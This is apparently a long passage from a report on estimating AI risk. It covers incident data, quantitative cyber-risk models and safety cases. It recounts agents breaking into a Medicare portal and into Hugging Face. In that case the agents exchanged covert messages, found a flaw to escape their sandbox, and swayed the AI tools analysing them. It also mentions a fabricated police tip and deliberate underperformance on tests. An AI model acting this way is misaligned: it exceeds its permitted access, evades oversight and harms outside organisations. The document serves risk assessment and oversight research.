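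In the United States, CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI cover research and testing both before and after release (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders can't tell what it has found. Most public information about incidents comes from the companies, the organisations their AI agents broke into, and journalists.

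The two best-known incidents of 2026 began inside OpenAI, during training and testing. They involved real defences and victims, but not ordinary customers.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model had to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had trouble getting the figures and then took unauthorised actions. On 18 June (19 June in Australia) it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

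Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the model could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

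The damage seems to have been small. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records. The main known consequence is the response, which included a forensic investigation and a government task force. However, OpenAI said in its first email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, and Anews reports that the company later said the model had accessed them. Anyone who recorded the case from the first email would have understated its severity.

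Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Australia's own systems failed to detect the breach. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI found it on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing old runs, and notified the agency that runs Medicare 30 days later, on 10 September. The notice was an email to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

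The case shows that an agent can break into a government website during a harmless research task, though one case can't show how often this happens. Because the task was harmless, the case is more relevant to ordinary use than an incident in which the agent was assigned to hack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during internal tests of how well models could hack, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI says the attack came mainly from an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved, and was a byproduct of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

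The agents had no internet access and weren't supposed to communicate, but they could install software through a service called Artifactory. In May they began leaving files there for one another. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that they used it so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI's staff investigated and locked the service down without realising the full extent of the problem. The agents then found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, reached the internet through it and attacked Hugging Face. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 that joined the attack.

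The agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems. According to The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they also got into a computer cluster inside OpenAI and obtained keys that exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet. These accounts describe what the agents reached, but not how much money or working time the victims lost. Assessors would need those figures to estimate severity.

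Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The agents' unsanctioned messages had started about two months earlier. Outsiders have been able to check only part of this account because OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack. METR also relied on AI models to analyse the records, and its chief scientist found that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the models' analysis. The motives the investigators attributed to the agents are therefore less certain than the number of messages.

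For estimating frequency, this case is much closer to one event than to 700, because the agents read one another's messages and one discovery could influence hundreds of them. Dividing 700 by 1,200 therefore does not mean that agents join such an attack 58% of the time. The number of agents matters more for estimating severity, since hundreds of agents can try far more routes into a network than one can.

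OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the danger from ordinary customers' agents is smaller than the incident suggests. But the incident is directly relevant to the risk from AI companies' own research, where developers run their newest models with fewer safeguards.

### The missing denominator

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. The incident count is uncertain, and the number of occasions is usually missing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing. The article, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, estimates that the true number is above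 80. If 30 cases occurred in 100,000 runs, the rate would be about 1 in 3,300, but if they occurred in a billion runs, it would be about 1 in 33 million.

An assessor also needs a denominator, such as the number of runs, to identify a trend in the incident rate. If the number of incidents doubles in a year while the number of runs grows fivefold, the rate has fallen by 60%. The total harm has still doubled if each incident does as much damage as before. A government planning its cyber defences needs the total, while a developer checking whether its training has improved needs the rate.

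Anthropic has provided one of the few incident counts that can be turned into a rate. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). That is about 1 in 47,000 runs. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval is about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

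But many of those runs may have had no internet access, so the model had no chance to break into a real system. The models that did reach the internet could do so because Anthropic and a partner misunderstood each other about the set-up. If only 1% of the runs were connected, the rate among those would be 1 in 470. In UK AISI's incident that July, where every run had internet access, agents acted out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs. That count includes actions less serious than break-ins, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

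OpenAI's figures are vaguer. The review that found the Medicare breach covered "billions" of runs, and the company has since notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or caused other unwanted effects. Suppose there were 50 incidents in two billion runs, a rate of 1 in 40 million. If the agent had internet access and met an obstacle it could get around in only one run in a thousand, the rate for those runs would be 1 in 40,000. To apply the result to office workers' agents, an assessor needs the second rate and an estimate of how often those agents face similar obstacles.

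### Which incidents become public

An incident enters the public record only if somebody detects it, recognises what it is and discloses it. If each step has a 50% chance, the public learns of one incident in eight, and 30 known cases would imply 240 in total. Nobody knows the real percentages, but OpenAI has found weaknesses at the first two steps. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes an agent that got around network restrictions in September 2026 and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then found earlier cases that its monitoring had underrated. In some alerts, an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for had been taken as a sign that it hadn't got past the restrictions at all.

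The number of known cases also depends on how hard companies look. The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI to search its old records, where it found the Medicare breach. The burst of disclosures from July to October is therefore weak evidence that agents were misbehaving more often than in the spring. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes everything it finds may also look more dangerous than one that does neither.

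Delays in discovering and confirming incidents make recent months look safer than they were. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company didn't notice for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. If every incident took three months to become public, a count at the end of October would include nothing that happened after July. Evidence can also disappear before anyone investigates, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days.

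Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure as long as reporting was voluntary.

### Small harms and rare disasters

Suppose an assessor has complete records of 80 incidents, none of them catastrophic. By the same reasoning as for clean test runs, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an incident turns into a catastrophe is about 3.7%. With 100 incidents a year, this record would not rule out three or four catastrophes annually.

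A few dozen incidents, nearly all of them small, may not be enough to extrapolate how rare the most damaging ones are. If incidents become one-tenth as common with each tenfold increase in damage, those that do 10,000 times as much damage will be 10,000 times rarer. If they become one-third as common with each tenfold increase, those same incidents will be only 81 times rarer. Assessors therefore need separate models for rare events.

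The largest harms may also come about in different ways. Website break-ins provide almost no information about whether a model could help someone release a pathogen. Even the damage from a break-in can depend on luck. The Medicare server held only aggregate statistics, but the same agent might have done much more harm if it had found a similar flaw in a server with patients' records.

### What the October 2026 practices would add

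The practices that CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October could improve these data. They define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must serve to limit the task or keep humans in charge, and policies count even if they are implicit. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one, according to National Law Review.

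The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins clearly meet the first definition. The agents' message exchange in May is harder to classify. It broke a restriction on communication, so a strict company might report it as an incident, while a lenient one might call it a near-miss or ignore it. If companies classify such events differently, their counts won't be comparable. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 recommended common report formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

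"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused by hijacking the agent, so the definition is useful for studying how often agents depart from their instructions on their own. Anyone assessing total harm would need to add data on hijacked agents from another source, because a stolen password harms its owner just as much whether or not the agent was hijacked.

If companies followed the practices, each incident would leave a detailed record:

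- time-stamped logs that agents can't alter, showing their actions, tool use and written reasoning
- the model's weights and the test environment, as far as investigators need them
- the results of a search for similar agents that did the same thing
- a report to CAISSI and the NSA on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them

Such records would be strong evidence about causes. Including near-misses would give assessors many more events to study than incidents alone, and could help them find a weakness before it causes damage.

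The agencies also advise companies to test their own monitors by attacking them. The share of staged escapes that a monitor detects could help correct the counts of real escapes, but the correction would be too small if real escapes are harder to detect than staged ones.

Reports from victims would provide another check. Suppose a company finds 30 incidents, the affected organisations independently find 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The company has found 12 of the victims' 20 incidents, or 60%, so its 30 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 50. This method underestimates the total if both sides tend to notice the same obvious cases. It would also have missed the Medicare breach, which the victim learned about from the company.

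The reporting practices cover individual events, so readers would still be unable to calculate how often such events occur unless companies also published how many runs they had made, with what access and under which safeguards. Companies already have most of this information in their logs. Publishing it might reveal something about their research, but rounded totals for each type of task would be enough to calculate a rough rate.

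The practices are also mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so they would produce little information about ordinary use. The Mitiga executive points out that a developer can see what its agent tried to do, but only the business using the agent can see what happened in its systems. NIST plans to examine reporting needs more broadly and may write separate guidance on misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

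A Senate bill would set a stricter rule for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, requiring them to report security incidents within 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reports. If the clock started when a company discovered an incident, a similar rule for OpenAI would have cut the time between its discovery of the Medicare breach and its email from 30 days to three. It would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, when the company didn't know what its agent had done.

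## Expert judgement and quantitative risk models

Nuclear engineers had to assess disasters too rare to count long before AI researchers did. The American reactor study WASH-1400, published in 1975, estimated the risk of a severe accident numerically, replacing the claim that one was impossible. Engineers can use such estimates to find which component contributes most to the danger and fix it first. Regulators can compare them with a limit. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

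Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into events that happen often enough to measure. As an invented example, suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and the emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times the operators need it. Damage to the core by this route then happens once in a million reactor-years. With 400 reactors in the world, that is about once in 2,500 years, which is too rare to estimate by waiting for accidents.

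Such a calculation can be badly wrong if failures share a cause. If two pumps each fail one time in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a power cut that stops both, both fail about one time in 1,000.

AI assessors can't use probabilistic risk assessment without adapting it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that assessors can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid with its generators, transformers and breakers. They also have little history of failures to draw on, and the system changes with every new release. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

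AI developers also can't offer the firm guarantees that other industries use alongside probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five use probabilities for the broad range of risks and deterministic guarantees for events they consider unacceptable. AI developers train a model rather than design its parts, so they have no design from which to prove that it will never do a particular thing.

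### From an attack to a yearly loss

A simple model of misuse multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
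| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $108 million | 5.4 |

No factor more than doubles, but the expected loss grows more than fivefold. An evaluator who measured only the chance of success would have found a 50% increase and missed most of the added risk. A defender can also use the table to set priorities. Holding attempts at 20 would cut the loss with AI to $54 million, compared with $72 million from holding the chance of success at 2%.

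The same calculation can include safeguards. If they deny AI help to 80% of attackers, and those attackers behave as they would have without AI, the expected loss is 0.8 × $20 million + 0.2 × $108 million, or about $38 million.

An expected loss of $20 million a year could come from 40 thefts of $500,000 every year, or from a $20 billion disaster once in 1,000 years. A government would prepare differently for these, so it may also want to know the probability that losses exceed a certain amount.

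### The SaferAI method

A team led by the research organisation SaferAI applied this kind of calculation to nine types of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which has six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI capability, ask experts how capability changes each factor, and combine their answers by simulation.

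The team defined a scenario by its attacker, its target and its type of attack. These can combine in hundreds of ways, so the team kept scenarios that were realistic, historically common and likely to be affected by AI. The nine it kept range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments by email to a state that spies on another country's government.

The team used MITRE ATT&CK to break an attack into steps. This public catalogue sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. The attacker must succeed at every tactic in a scenario, so the model multiplies the tactics' probabilities of success, each of which assumes success at the previous tactic. Some tactics offer a choice of techniques. If one technique works 10% of the time and another 30%, an attacker who can try both independently succeeds 37% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), compared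 with at most 30% for an attacker who must choose one.

The risk model uses two benchmarks to measure AI capability. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and chose five that covered the range. It then asked experts to imagine that a given task was the hardest one an AI model could solve reliably, and to estimate each factor in the risk model for attackers with full access to that AI model. The answers link benchmark scores to each factor, so an assessor can use a new AI model's score to estimate the factors without convening the experts again.

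The link between benchmark scores and risk estimates is weakest for steps of an attack that don't resemble the benchmark tasks. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, for example, but the ransomware risk model needs an estimate of how often victims pay. The experts disagreed widely about whether an AI model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Some thought it could find more valuable data to threaten the victim with. Others answered that payment depends mostly on company policy, and that the police have professional negotiators.

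The human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each was asked to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five capability levels. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. In this modified Delphi study, the experts first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and finally revised their estimates alone.

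Such a study can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills, so the team used a language model for the other eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

Finally, a program combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses. It matters that each draw uses only one expert's answers, because people who expect a large effect on one factor may expect it on others. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. Keeping their answers together multiplies the average loss by 8.5, halfway between 1 and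 16, while mixing their answers factor by factor multiplies it by only 1.5⁴, or about 5.

### The ransomware model without AI

The attackers in this scenario are groups of about ten people with around $1 million. They exploit flaws in software that faces the internet, encrypt the victim's files and threaten to publish stolen data. Their targets have 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues estimated these values for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help:

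| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving between machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
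| Controlling the machines remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Getting the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely probabilities gives a 1.9% chance that an attempt ends in a payment. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would collect about 38 ransoms a year. This is only a rough check on the model, because a most likely value is not an average. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the team calculates the average as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the smallest and largest possible values and m is the most likely one. If the number of groups could range from 1 to 40, with 10 most likely, the average would be 13.5.

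The inputs rest on further estimates. To reach the figure of ten groups, the team started with about 700 criminals or gangs that rent ransomware from larger operators. It assumed that roughly 200 of them were groups of the right kind, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those attackers both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% of that last set got in through software flaws. The team based the number of attempts on an estimate of the groups' working time, which gave 150 a year, and on past attacks, which gave 350.

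The result roughly fits what is known about real gangs. At a 1.9% success rate, 200 attempts a year would produce almost four payments per group, and the records suggest that these criminals had about three to six victims each per year. But the agreement isn't an independent check, because the team also used the records to estimate the number of attempts. The records may also include victims who never paid.

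The team tested its review process by secretly changing three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three altered ones. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and an estimate can look reasonable to an expert and still be wrong.

The table also shows how a result from a simulated network could enter a risk model. Such a network tests, roughly, whether an AI agent can run code, gain privileges, map the network and move between machines. If an agent never failed at these steps, the chance of a payment would rise from 1.9% to 9.9%. It could rise further only with better results at the other steps, such as getting in or persuading the victim to pay. The numbers of attackers and attempts have no such limit, so an AI model that brings in many new attackers could add more risk than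 one that never fails on a simulated network.

### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with AI at two levels of capability. The first was the best AI of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an agent based on OpenAI's o3 solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

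The AI of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing, because the estimators thought AI could already write personalised emails and research victims. The hypothetical AI raised the estimates significantly further. No factor dominated across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The estimators said that the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure limited attempts.

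The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 could mislead and slow skilled attackers. The decrease may also come from the estimation method. The language model often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range where the baseline range had a long upper tail. This lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

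Comparing human and simulated experts gives reason for caution about the eight scenarios that humans did not estimate. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's. If the human experts were right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios may also understate the effect of AI.

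The experts' estimates also had problems. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently overlooking it, and another gave the same answer for every capability level. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement into account. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38, though even a perfect correlation wouldn't have shown that the group was right.

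Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates for "current" AI are also out of date, because the models that solved Zero Energy in December 2026 are much more capable than those of October 2025.

### How errors multiply

Multiplying uncertain factors produces a much more uncertain result. Suppose the invented loss calculation has five factors because it splits the chance of success into getting into a network and taking control of it. If an assessor's estimate of each factor could be up to three times too high or too low, the true value of a factor estimated at 10 could be anywhere from 3.3 to 30.

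If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The assessor therefore knows the product to within a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in either direction. The estimate of $20 million becomes a range from $1.7 million to $233 million.

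If the errors all go in the same direction, they don't cancel out, and the product could be too high or too low by a factor of up to 3⁵, or 243. The range then runs from about $82,000 to almost $5 billion. Errors can go in the same direction when one expert supplies every estimate, or when all the estimates rely on the same faulty report.

The average loss also shifts upwards, because losses can't fall below zero but can be far larger than the typical loss. If the median is $20 million, the twelvefold range is a 95% interval and the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the average loss is about $44 million. The human experts' estimates in the ransomware study produced an even more skewed distribution, in which more than three-quarters of the simulated losses were smaller than the average.

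The ratio between two estimated losses can be more reliable than either estimate. If the assessor has misjudged the number of attackers by the same factor with and without AI, the error cancels when one loss is divided by the other, and the ratio of 5.4 is unaffected. This is one reason Murray and colleagues consider their results more useful for ranking risks than for predicting losses in dollars. The ratio still contains errors, because the experts also have to estimate how much AI changes each factor.

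Murray and colleagues warn that if evaluators fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every risk estimate based on its test scores will be too low. They expect that this uncertainty, if included in the estimates, would outweigh any other. For example, if there is a 20% chance that the tests missed an ability that makes the risk ten times higher, the expected risk is 2.8 times the original estimate. Adding more scenarios would not reduce this error, because the same faulty tests could affect them all.

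### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Because there is so much uncertainty, the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues sorts both likelihood and severity into bands that span orders of magnitude. An assessor might put the likelihood of a harm between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year without having to defend a figure such as 0.4%. The framework collects the results in a report card, with the evidence and assumptions behind them.

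Their search for risks is also much broader than SaferAI's. Assessors systematically review a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and trace how each could harm society. They also work backwards from possible harms to possible causes. This makes them less likely to overlook a danger just because it has not happened before. Murray and colleagues object that this method can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

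Bands work well for sorting a long list of dangers into those that need urgent study and those that can wait, but they are poor at measuring how much AI changes a risk. If a model raises a yearly probability from 0.2% to 0.6%, the risk triples but stays in the same band, while an increase from 0.9% to 1.1% moves it into the next one. SaferAI's method can show both changes, but each scenario takes a lot of work, and its nine scenarios don't add up to the total cyber risk.

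### Asking for the outcome directly

An assessor could ask experts for the final probability directly, without modelling each step. Murray and colleagues accept that this has advantages. An expert who has followed many break-ins may have a good sense of how often a state gets into a company's network, without being able to list every way in. A model of the steps includes only the routes that the modellers thought of, so if they include only one of two equally likely routes, they may miss about half of the risk.

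Small errors in estimating each step also compound over a long chain. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the attack succeeds 35% of the time. An expert who estimates each step at 80% would calculate 11%, less than a third of the true value. Experts who estimate separate steps may also picture different attacks, so the product of their estimates could correspond to no coherent attack.

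The argument for modelling the steps is that a single number is hard to examine. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, neither can tell where they disagree. With a list of steps, they may find that they disagree only about how many criminals would join in, and look for evidence on that. Defenders can also use the steps to see where to intervene, and evaluators can connect a test of one ability to the step that needs it. Splitting works best when each part is easier to estimate than the whole, so SaferAI stops splitting a step when there is good data on its outcome but little on the ways of reaching it.

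A direct estimate of risk doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the novice laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift. They may have assumed that uplift multiplies the risk from novices by five and leaves the rest unchanged. In that case, novices must account for a quarter of the original risk, since 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2. The forecasters could also have expected experienced scientists to benefit, or assumed that novices would still fail at other steps. The ratio is consistent with all of these explanations, and it doesn't give the absolute yearly probability.

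A mixed approach starts from a concrete test result and estimates its effect on the final harm. Murray and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti that does this for biological attacks. Righetti estimates, for example, how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled an additional 10 percentage points of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The estimate still depends on judgement about how many people would try, but researchers can update it when somebody runs the corresponding experiment.

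Nobody has yet shown whether expert judgement or quantitative models predict AI harms better, because there are too few outcomes to compare with the predictions. Using both is sensible for now. If a model of the steps leading to a harm gives a probability of 0.01% and experts asked directly give 1%, either the model is missing a route to the harm or the experts are overlooking an obstacle, and an assessor can try to find out which.

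### What the institutes publish

The institutes mostly publish evidence that could go into a risk model, such as success rates on simulated networks or the hours needed to break a safeguard. None of these figures is a yearly probability of harm or an expected loss. The institutes may have such estimates but not share them.

AI safety institutes haven't agreed on whether to use risk models. Uplift studies like the one UK AISI commissioned from RAND could replace some of the expert judgements in a model of cyberattacks, but they measure only one factor in the overall risk.

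The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks themselves, as Touzet and colleagues note. The AI Office has legal powers, so it is better placed than an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation to examine how the companies reached their estimates.

The UK government's National Risk Register places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact, which Touzet and colleagues describe as semi-quantitative. The NCSC uses words, such as "perhaps likely" in its assessment of the newest models. Using words is often the honest choice when evidence is thin, but an assessor can't reliably combine verbal estimates. If one reader takes "likely" to mean 55% and another 80%, the first would put the chance of three likely steps in a row at 17% and the second at 51%.

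Publishing numbers would expose the institutes to more criticism, because a number can turn out to be wrong. It would also bring them closer to meeting the Network's own demand for falsifiable estimates. For instance, the SaferAI ransomware model predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. If AI reached that level and criminals used it, but security companies saw no such rise, that would count against the prediction. The test would be imperfect, because defences and the available AI models would also have changed.

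### Risks without precedent

Uplift models work poorly for attacks that have never happened, because multiplying a baseline of zero by any amount of uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. An assessor would have to estimate, without a baseline, how many amateurs would try once AI made it feasible, which is much harder than estimating how much an existing crime would grow.

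A record with no past events puts only a loose upper limit on an event's probability. Thirty years without a certain kind of biological attack would rule out a constant yearly probability above about 10%, by the same calculation as for clean test runs. That limit is far too high to be reassuring when an attack could kill millions. It is also a poor guide to the coming year if AI has changed what attackers can do.

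The largest losses need separate attention even where there is a baseline. Experts in the SaferAI study gave ranges for average damage, but few people can judge intuitively how much a rare catastrophe adds to an average. If 999 of 1,000 successful attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.1 million. More than 90% of that comes from the $1 billion attack, which an expert might never have seen. Murray and colleagues therefore expect their method to underestimate such risks, and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

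### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Unlike a failing pipe in a reactor, an attacker looks for the weakest point in a network. Criminals also change their methods when the old ones stop making money. The ransomware group Cl0p was once known for both encrypting and stealing data, but now increasingly just steals it. A risk model built around encryption would gradually become less relevant, even if all its estimates had been right.

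The factors also influence one another. If AI doubles the chance of success, ransomware becomes more profitable and more people may take it up. If the number of attackers grew by half as a result, the loss would triple. SaferAI's models don't include this link between success and the number of attackers.

Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their initial models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. This may be reasonable for the first months after a new capability appears, but less so for later years. If companies followed the NCSC's advice and fixed vulnerabilities within hours, attackers would get in less often, and the model would overestimate the loss. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no safeguards.

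### Loss of control

Estimates are least settled for cases in which an AI system itself causes harm and its operators can't stop it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a world without AI can't serve as a baseline for these cases. They believe their method could still work, because such a scenario also has an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. So far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

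A loss-of-control model might multiply the number of tasks that give an agent the opportunity to cause harm, the chance that it tries, the chance that it is able to, the chance that oversight fails, and the damage. The institutes can provide some evidence for each of the three probabilities. But the chance that an agent tries depends heavily on its instructions. Varying them changed GPT-6 Astra's rate of simulated supply-chain attacks about thirtyfold, so an assessor who didn't know what instructions real users give would have a similarly wide range of uncertainty about this probability, even before considering the other factors.

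The factors may also be positively correlated, since an agent capable of causing serious damage may be better at avoiding detection. If oversight catches 99% of attempts by agents in general but only half of those by the most capable agents, applying the 99% figure to the most capable agents would understate their risk fiftyfold.

The list of scenarios is also incomplete. Wisakanto and colleagues note that an AI system may fail in ways that nobody has put in the diagram, and recommend leaving a generous margin for them. No calculation shows how large that margin should be. A developer or government can still use a loss-of-control model to identify which safeguards would interrupt the most scenarios, but has much less reason to trust its estimate of the total probability.

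## Safety cases and risk thresholds

A safety case is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. For an AI model, it sets out the reasoning behind the decision on whether to release the model. The evidence might include results from a simulated network, an uplift study and a safeguard test, plus a risk model whose estimate could be twelve times too high or too low. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers now also write them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

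*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Every safety case therefore depends on somebody's view of how much risk is acceptable.

### A short example for cyber misuse

The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claims, and the assumptions are conditions the writer takes as given. The writer should also list the conditions under which the argument might fail, which Touzet and colleagues call defeaters.

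Suppose a company wants to release a fairly weak model to the public:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Access to the model won't noticeably help low-skilled attackers take over small companies' networks |
| Argument | The model can't do a set of hacking tasks, the tasks cover the ways it could help such attackers, and the testers got the best out of it |
| Evidence | The model solved none of 60 tasks, specialists matched the tasks to past attacks, and a second team spent two weeks failing to raise the score |
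| Assumptions | Attackers spend no more on computing than the testers did, and nobody retrains the model |

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four categories of safety argument, the first of which is total inability. This argument is attractive because a model that can't help an attacker needs no safeguards, but it holds only if all three of its premises are true.

The first premise is that the model can't do the tasks. If the tasks are independent, failing all 60 is compatible with a success rate of up to 4.9%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers could strengthen the premise by running each task many times and checking how close the model came to succeeding.

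The second premise, that the tasks cover the threat, is usually harder to defend. Nobody can directly test the claim about real attackers, so the writer replaces it with one about test tasks, which Touzet and colleagues warn introduces approximation. All 60 tasks might concern software flaws, for example, while the model helps attackers most by writing convincing emails to a company's staff. A model that fails every task alone might still help a person who can correct its mistakes, and only an experiment with people would show this. Specialists could check coverage by listing the steps of recent attacks and looking for a task that matches each one. If they found matches for six steps out of ten, the test results would provide no evidence about the other four.

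The third premise is that the elicitation was good enough. A low token cap alone could have made GPT-6.2 Astra look unable to solve Zero Energy. The second team's two weeks of work make it less likely that the first team missed an easy improvement. A better check would be to try the same methods on a model that developers had trained to hide a known ability. The premise could also become false after the model's release if somebody builds better tools for it.

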